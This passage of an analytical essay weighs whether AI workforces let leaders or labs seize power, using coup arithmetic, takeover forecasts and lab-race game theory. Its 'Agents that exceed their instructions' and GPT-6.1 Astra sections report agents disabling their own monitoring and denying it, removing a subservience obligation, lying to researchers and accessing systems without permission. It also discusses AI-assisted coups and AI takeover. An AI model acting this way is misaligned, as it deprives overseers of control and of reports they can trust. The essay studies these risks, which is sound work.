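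A government could reduce the danger by using several models. If it divided the 20 units equally among models that decided independently, the chance of full compliance would fall from 90% with one model to 81% with two and 66% with four. The EuroSafeAI post suggests giving models different allegiances so that they check each other, as James Madison hoped rival ambitions would do under the American constitution. But Cotra expects developers to train military AI systems in broadly similar ways. If so, models from different suppliers might accept or refuse the same orders.

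The 0.9 can also change much faster for AI than for an army. A government would need years to replace reluctant officers, but a lab can replace every copy of a model with a new version at once. But an inspector can give a model the same unlawful order thousands of times and count the refusals, which nobody can do with a regiment. That would be very useful if the model behaved the same way in the test as in a real crisis.

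### Whom the leader would still need

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that members of a small winning coalition have more to lose by changing sides. An AI workforce would make the coalition smaller, so the remaining members should be more loyal. It probably wouldn't reduce the coalition to one person, because somebody would still have to maintain the models, run the data centres and supply the chips.

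The people who maintain an AI workforce might be harder to do without than the people it replaced. Suppose a ruler needs at least 90 of 100 officers to obey, and each officer obeys independently with probability 0.9. The ruler succeeds about 58% of the time. AI then replaces all the officers, but any of the five engineers who maintain it could shut it down. If each engineer also obeys independently with probability 0.9, all five comply about 59% of the time, so the ruler is hardly any safer.

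A ruler can select and pay five people more easily than 100. A budget of $10 million a year gives 100 supporters $100,000 each, or five supporters $2 million each. If the money and careful selection raised each engineer's chance of obeying to 0.99, all five would comply 95% of the time.

An AI workforce also wouldn't necessarily strengthen the organisation's current leader. OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Altman in 2023 after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI had been able to do their work, the directors could have let them leave, and Altman would probably have stayed out. Replacing the staff would have given more power to the people who legally controlled the company, who were then Altman's opponents. A government could also seize a highly automated lab more easily, because it wouldn't need to persuade the researchers to stay.

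*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that political opponents, insiders or hackers might take over the AI systems that run a military. A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI therefore faces less risk of mutiny but more risk that someone will seize control of those systems.

### Probability forecasts

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

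Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. They are less likely because the company's home government would probably notice the threat and could intervene.

The two assumptions make a large difference. If someone thinks superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and that researchers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, the forecast adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 8%, to their estimate of the overall risk. Any further risk would come from futures the forecast leaves out, such as one in which weaker AI is enough to keep a dictator in power.

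The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* reports that team members disagree about how likely a chief executive is to use AI to become dictator. Their estimates range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI doesn't take over by itself, and would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups. Nonplus's 8% falls inside this range, but that is only weak evidence of agreement because the two forecasts have different conditions and count different outcomes.

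No one can derive such figures from past cases, because there haven't been any. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small differences in such inputs can change the result a lot. The AI Futures Project's scenario requires AI that has the goals its developers intended, tests too poor to expose a plot, one company with a commanding lead, and a chief executive who wants to take over. If each of these has a probability of 0.3, assuming the previous ones hold, their combined probability is 0.8%. Raising each to 0.6 makes it 13%, sixteen times as high.

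The last requirement is the hardest to judge from outside, but OpenAI's founders did worry about it. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, revealed in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, in which Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should avoid "an AGI dictatorship", meaning one based on AI that can do most intellectual work. Sutskever thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

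Some of the other requirements will become easier to judge. If the leading labs stay within a few months of one another, as they were in mid-2026, a single company's leader will have much less chance of success. Reliable tests for hidden loyalties would also lower estimates of that chance. The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and considerably more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It recommends requiring labs to disclose more about their work early on, and monitoring everyone at a lab in a way that no employee can disable. It also wants a lab's internal AI to follow the lab's official rules for its models.

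The project thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely if alignment turns out to be so hard that governments have to coordinate a slowdown, since officials would then be watching the labs closely. But close supervision would give a head of government more control over the same AI, which could increase the larger part of nonplus's 23%. A forecaster who hears that a state has taken charge of its labs should therefore lower the estimate for company leaders and may have to raise the one for heads of government.

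### Why organisations may gain more than individuals

Ordinary people will have AI too, and it might help them resist. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Jan Kulveit imagines that everyone has a personal AI that faithfully represents their interests. He argues that companies and states would still gain more, because they would have their own AI representatives and could spend far more on them.

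A company's thinking now happens in human brains, so someone in a dispute with a large company faces other people and can sometimes outsmart them. A cheap personal model would have much less chance against the best model running on a large budget. Companies also lose a lot of efficiency by spreading their thinking across many people, who misunderstand one another and have to wait for decisions. AI could remove much of this inefficiency, which a single person doesn't have. Kulveit bets that it would be easier to "upload Google" than to upload a person. A company can also design its AI systems to work together, while the representatives of a million people with different aims might struggle to cooperate.

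To illustrate the starting point, he supposes that individuals have 60% of the agency in the world, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI doubled what individuals could do and quadrupled what companies and states could do, the total would rise from 100 to 280, and individuals' share would fall to 120/280, or about 43%. Everyone would be able to do more, but individuals would be weaker relative to organisations.

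The multipliers are invented, and Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability affect bargaining outcomes. His group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate, but it cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. He thinks personal AI would help a little and would prefer people to have it, but his remedy is a state that sets out to empower its citizens. That assumes the state isn't already an extension of its leader.

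*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem down into whether people have AI agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many they can run. These advantages can multiply one another, and people with identical agents may get different results because some use them more skilfully. The paper cites negotiation studies in which a company's sophisticated agent consistently exploited a consumer's weaker one.

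The number of AI agents matters more for some tasks than for others. A company negotiating one contract may gain little by adding a thousand more agents. But a government that wants to read every citizen's messages, or a company that wants to flood a public consultation with comments, needs a very large number. A leader's greatest advantage over citizens would therefore probably be in tasks like surveillance and propaganda, for which earlier rulers needed thousands of willing employees.

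Sharp and colleagues also describe forces in the other direction. The cost of running AI is falling, and better models bring diminishing gains on many tasks, so a cheap agent may be good enough. Agents could let a small company or activist group do work that used to require a large staff. Some studies found that earlier AI tools helped the least experienced workers most, although Sharp and colleagues question whether this will continue once agents do whole jobs by themselves. Cloud providers, banks and large software platforms could also limit other people's agents by refusing them access, but open technical standards would make that harder.

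### Agents that exceed their instructions

A large AI workforce extends a leader's reach only if it obeys. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI thought they might simply have been too persistent but had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

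A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents in its first reports under a new disclosure policy. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

The agents in the October reports kept working, but they did more than OpenAI wanted and made it harder for OpenAI to find out. A leader in that position loses some of the information that any agent needs about its situation, much like a president whose advisers slant their briefings. The arithmetic of refusal leaves this problem out, because any unit that carries out the order counts as obedient, whatever else it does.

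We can't estimate from these cases how often agents disobey, because OpenAI selected them and we don't know how many other tasks went well. Even a very low rate could matter to a leader with a large workforce. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and exceeded their instructions in one out of every 100,000, they would do so ten times a day. A software company might tolerate that, but a single agent acting on its own initiative could expose a group planning a coup on the first day.

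But employees exceed their instructions too, and a leader can gain from AI that doesn't obey perfectly. If only 30% of officers would carry out an illegal order, AI systems that carried it out 60% of the time and sometimes caused trouble would still serve the leader better. The premise that AI is obedient is false if it means that AI always does what its owner wants, but it could still be true if it means that AI obeys more often than people would.

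### The reply that nobody has solved alignment

People who think alignment will fail may conclude that leaders have as much to fear from AI as everyone else. Those who warn about coups mostly acknowledge that alignment could fail. The EuroSafeAI post openly assumes that AI does what its operators want and calls this "a tall ask". The AI Futures Project assumes both that developers can give AI the goals they intend and that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, and it notes that these assumptions are in tension.

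A leader would face the same difficulty. The project observes that, from outside, a chief executive who takes over with the help of loyal AI looks the same as an AI that uses the chief executive and later turns on them. Anyone who tried to take over this way would have to be unreasonably confident about the AI's goals, which they couldn't inspect. The project hopes this will deter people, and it may deter cautious ones. But if several leaders judged their AI's loyalty, the one who acted would probably be the one who had most overestimated it.

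An attempt could also be disastrous even if the leader was wrong about the AI's alignment. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup with AI and a takeover by AI would follow nearly the same course, with superhuman AI seizing power either for a small group that controls it or for itself. A commenter on their post adds that an attempted coup would make it easy for misaligned AI to take power instead. Leaders who try are therefore still a concern, even though doubts about alignment are a good reason to question whether they would end up in control.

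### AI that puts the law before its owner

Cotra suggests that labs train AI to obey the law rather than the company, which would change whom an AI workforce serves. The EuroSafeAI post also favors models that follow the law over models that only follow their operator. Many countries already require human soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders, and AI soldiers trained this way would likewise refuse to drag lawmakers out of a parliament. Copies of a model would refuse together, which would work against the leader. If a model refused an illegal order with probability 0.99 and all its copies decided alike, the order would have a 1% chance of success, however many units the leader commanded.

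But the law is often unclear. Two federal courts reached different results in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and an AI official told to cut off Anthropic in March could not have known how either case would end. A leader with enough support can also change the law. In 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and a machine that obeyed whatever law was in force would have obeyed Hitler.

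A model could also misclassify a lawful order as illegal during a war, and every copy might then stop fighting at once. Governments will therefore be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse orders, and a leader who intends to give illegal orders will be even more reluctant. Outsiders would also need a way to verify that the lab had trained the model as promised and that the military was running that version.

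A more modest rule would have AI refuse only what is clearly illegal and require several people to approve other important orders. If three officials each had a 30% chance of approving an improper order, and decided independently, all three would approve it 2.7% of the time. The rule would restore part of the protection that a leader's dependence on people used to provide. It would fail if the leader could appoint all three officials, so they should answer to different institutions, such as a court, a legislature and a ministry.

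Labs face a similar choice in their own work. AI that takes orders from the chief executive would make the lab an extension of that person. If the AI followed the charter and the board's decisions, it would keep serving the company's goals after the chief executive left, and the lab would be more like a group agent. With an AI workforce, an inspector could test this without waiting for a real conflict between the leader and the company, by giving the model an invented one and recording which one the model's response favored.

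## Checking whether competition explains the outcome better

A lab whose AI workforce followed the company's charter instead of its chief executive would still have rivals. If competition forced every lab into much the same choices, it would matter little whom the AI obeyed, and replacing Altman, Amodei or even a whole company would change little. This explanation is structural because it derives the outcome from incentives and positions, regardless of who occupies them.

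### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Critch calls the walk robust because it continues when something distracts one walker, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who leads and who follows.

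Critch thinks reforming or shutting down one AI company might not prevent a disaster, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

In his main story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make faster and more profitable decisions than firms that don't, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. The most automated firms trade more and more with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Regulators can't follow what these firms are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether they still serve people. Because the firms sell plentiful goods at very low prices, it is hard to prove in court that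 they do harm. By the time people agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a comment, Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who gave Critch input on the idea, says that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such processes better than the actions of particular firms do.

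A critic could ask when a firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would start using up their drinking water. This question doesn't come up in Critch's story because nobody can read the real objectives of the firms' AI systems. The story therefore depends on both competition and AI that people can't check.

### States and economies that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms therefore have to attract workers and please customers, and governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers.

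If AI did most of the work, these reasons to serve people would weaken even if nobody was trying to seize power. A firm that insisted on human approval for its decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that kept people in charge of its defence might fall behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to such pressure to replace those who resist it.

Leaders could lose control as well. A politician might stay in office but rely on AI to decide which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Using one institution to correct another could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

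The best existing evidence comes from countries that depend mainly on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country already has.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains outcomes on a large scale even if everyone is free to ignore it for a while. So a lab could delay one model without contradicting their account. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios, observes that the scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption would be false if labs managed to stop together.

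### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to race or slow down for safety. The table shows their payoffs for each combination of choices, with Lab A's payoff first.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result doesn't depend on who runs either lab, as long as every possible leader would value the outcomes the same way.

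Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same comparison and reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories say that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They know the industry well, but those who intend to keep working in it also have a motive to believe this.

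A leader with different goals would change the result, but not necessarily end the race. Suppose A's new chief executive values slowing down for its own sake, which adds 1.5 to A's payoff when it slows down. A now gets 4.5 by slowing down if B does too, and 2.5 if B races, so it slows down either way. B still races, and gets 4 instead of 2 because A has slowed down.

Fear of a disaster could matter more. If both leaders thought racing alone was so dangerous that it was worth only 2.5, each would prefer to slow down if the other did, since slowing down together is worth 3, but would still race if the other raced. Either both slowing down or both racing would then be stable. Which one happened would depend on what the leaders expected of each other, so a leader whom rivals trusted could make a great difference.

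Labs also face each other repeatedly. Suppose each slows down until the other races, then always races. If there is a chance *c* of another round after each one, slowing down is worth 3/(1 − *c*) in total. Racing is worth 4 once and then 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2*c*/(1 − *c*). Slowing down is at least as good when *c* is 0.5 or more. If a lab can race for two rounds before its rival notices, *c* has to be at least 0.71. If the first lab to build superintelligence wins permanently, its rival has no later round in which to punish it.

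A binding agreement would change the payoffs by penalizing racing. If the penalty is more than 1, slowing down is the better choice whatever the other lab does. If inspectors catch half the violations, the penalty has to be more than 2. Private companies can't easily impose such penalties on each other, and the antitrust suit of September 2026 shows the legal risk of trying.

They would also have to agree on what counts as racing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower figure usually means a more capable model. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that the labs' figures are hard to compare because models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

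Suppose two equally capable models have a total prediction error of 1,000 on the same text, but the first divides it into 1,400 tokens and the second into 1,600. Their errors per token are about 0.71 and 0.63. If the agreement required labs to stop when the error per token reached 0.70, only the second model's lab would have to stop. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, which could correct this discrepancy.

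### Swapping leaders and swapping incentives

Two thought experiments help distinguish the leader's influence from that of the lab's incentives. The first changes the leader but keeps the lab's rivals, customers, investors and legal risks the same. The second keeps the leader and changes those incentives. The table gives invented probabilities that a lab delays a risky model.

| | Closest rival is a few weeks behind | Closest rival is a year behind |
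|---|---|---|
| Bold leader | 10% | 30% |
| Cautious leader | 15% | 80% |

Replacing the bold leader with the cautious one raises the chance of a delay by only 5 percentage points when the rival is close, but by 50 points when the rival is a year behind. An observer who had watched this lab only during a close race would therefore underestimate how much its leader matters when it has a long lead.

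Leaders rarely change while everything else stays the same, which is why the study of national leaders relied on deaths in office. Still, a new chief executive reversing a safety policy in an unchanged market would be good evidence that the leader matters, as would a lab accepting a lasting loss that its rivals avoided. Competition would be the better explanation if new leaders kept policies they had criticised, if labs with very different leaders ended up with the same policies, or if one leader changed course whenever a rival caught up.

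### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and observers expected it to be much better at working without human help.

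*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that would have helped OpenAI compete was therefore closely connected to the fault that delayed the model's release.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit a simple race to release the most capable model, but a company that cared only about its own position could have made the same decision. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers already had something new. It was also short of computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop new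 sign-ups for its $200 subscription. Another popular model would have brought in less money than usual if OpenAI couldn't serve everyone who wanted it.

Another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would also have been expensive, especially for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. A company interested only in money might therefore have waited, like the invented lab that held back more models after the penalty for harm rose.

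The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so OpenAI may have wanted to look responsible. But Beaumont notes that *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision first. If OpenAI had acted mainly for publicity, it would probably have announced the decision itself, unless somebody there deliberately leaked it to the newspaper.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set the company back by weeks, and it remained among the leading labs. OpenAI was able to wait despite the competition. It is less clear that a different leader would have decided differently. Jain's predecessor had left only recently, and OpenAI's safety staff were still able to object to a release, which suggests that the job mattered as well as the person doing it. Records showing that OpenAI had set its standard before it saw the test results, and had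 applied it to models unknown to outsiders, would be better evidence that it cared about safety for reasons other than reputation and legal risk.

### Different policies under similar pressure

Comparing labs comes closer to testing what would happen if a lab had a different leader. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its own safeguards. Both companies were preparing to go public and faced a voluntary federal review, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If competition had dictated their policies, they should have made the same choice.

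But the pressure on them was only partly the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for caution: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the first Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, but only after someone had accidentally given them internet access. OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A chief executive who cared nothing for safety might therefore have paused to keep them.

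An observer going by the leaders' reputations would have predicted the reverse, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. Altman led OpenAI both before and after it changed course, so a change of leader can't explain the pause. But more than Altman's incentives changed in July. He said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and a leader who learns that a danger is real may act differently even if the incentives stay the same.

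The pause and the new safeguards set OpenAI back. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. For a lab that quadruples its computing capacity every year, that is about seven weeks of growth. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI was asking rivals to accept shared limits at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise this harm.

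The government can also cause release dates to differ. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to let officials approve access customer by customer. Someone comparing only the dates might mistake such a delay for caution on Altman's part.

Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of Claude is better evidence of discretion than any of these delays, because other labs had accepted the Pentagon's business. The refusal may have pleased Anthropic's staff and some customers, but the company couldn't have known whether that would make up for losing defence work.

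According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in late November that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. A promise like this is easy to keep until a rival is about to build superintelligence. If OpenAI still held back then, it would be hard to explain the decision by competition.

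### The dispute over who is in control

Some descriptions of the race give little weight to anyone's decisions. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and says their only constraints are financial and physical. OpenAI's decision in September fits that description only if its reasons were financial.

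Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser under President Obama, thinks such language helps leaders avoid responsibility. *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a circle of excuses in which companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say that China makes stopping impossible. Rhodes calls this powerlessness an illusion. He writes that even leaders who warn about AI, such as Amodei, keep going "as if they are powerless to control the companies they have built".

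Rhodes is right that the people who complain about the race also help create it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race benefits the executives who tell it. A leader who persuades a government to race can't fairly say that the race just happened to the industry.

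But most of Rhodes's remedies are ones that follow from the two-lab game. He wants safety tests for every model before release, compulsory incident reports and clear prohibitions. If the government won't act, he wants the companies to agree on a slowdown. These measures would change the incentives for everyone, but they would do little if the leaders' characters were the whole problem.

The game also offers a way to judge the excuse. A chief executive who says that competition alone prevents a slowdown should support a rule that binds all the labs, backed by inspections and penalties. One who makes that argument but lobbies against such a rule has chosen to race. Altman told reporters in July that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the employees' petition, and OpenAI has since called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. That is consistent with the excuse, although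 it is easier to support shared standards in general than to accept a specific penalty.

Describing a few leaders as all-powerful is the opposite mistake. It encourages people to think that removing Altman or Musk would solve the problem, when a successor would have the same investors, rivals and need for chips. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and changed some important policies at their own lab, but they also added a competitor for customers and computing capacity.

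### When both accounts are true

Critch compares the two accounts to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body at different levels. One can prevent a disaster like the production web by giving each company's AI better goals, reducing the pressure to compete, or both. He considers both kinds of action valuable and arguably necessary.

The two accounts also overlap. In the two-lab game, each lab has a goal, knows its situation and responds to consequences, so each would pass Kenton and colleagues' test of agency. People who explain a race by incentives therefore often assume that the labs are agents, and deny only that it matters much which agents they are. Only explanations based on survival, in which the cautious labs run out of money, don't need that assumption.

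Both accounts can be right when they answer different questions. Competition may explain why every leading lab builds more capable models, while who is in charge may explain why one lab sells to the military, publishes its incidents or waits a month before a release. In the invented table, the leader mattered most when the lab was a year ahead. A government that gave every lab more time, for example by making them all pass the same tests, would reduce the pressure to race and could give leaders more freedom to make different choices.

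The accounts conflict only when they imply different predictions about the same decision. Suppose Altman left OpenAI and its next model failed its safety tests as badly as GPT-6.1 Astra did, while rivals were just as close and the legal risks were the same. If competition and legal risk explain the September 2026 decision, his successor would shelve the model too. If the successor released it, then Altman, or the people he listened to, influenced the 2026 decision.
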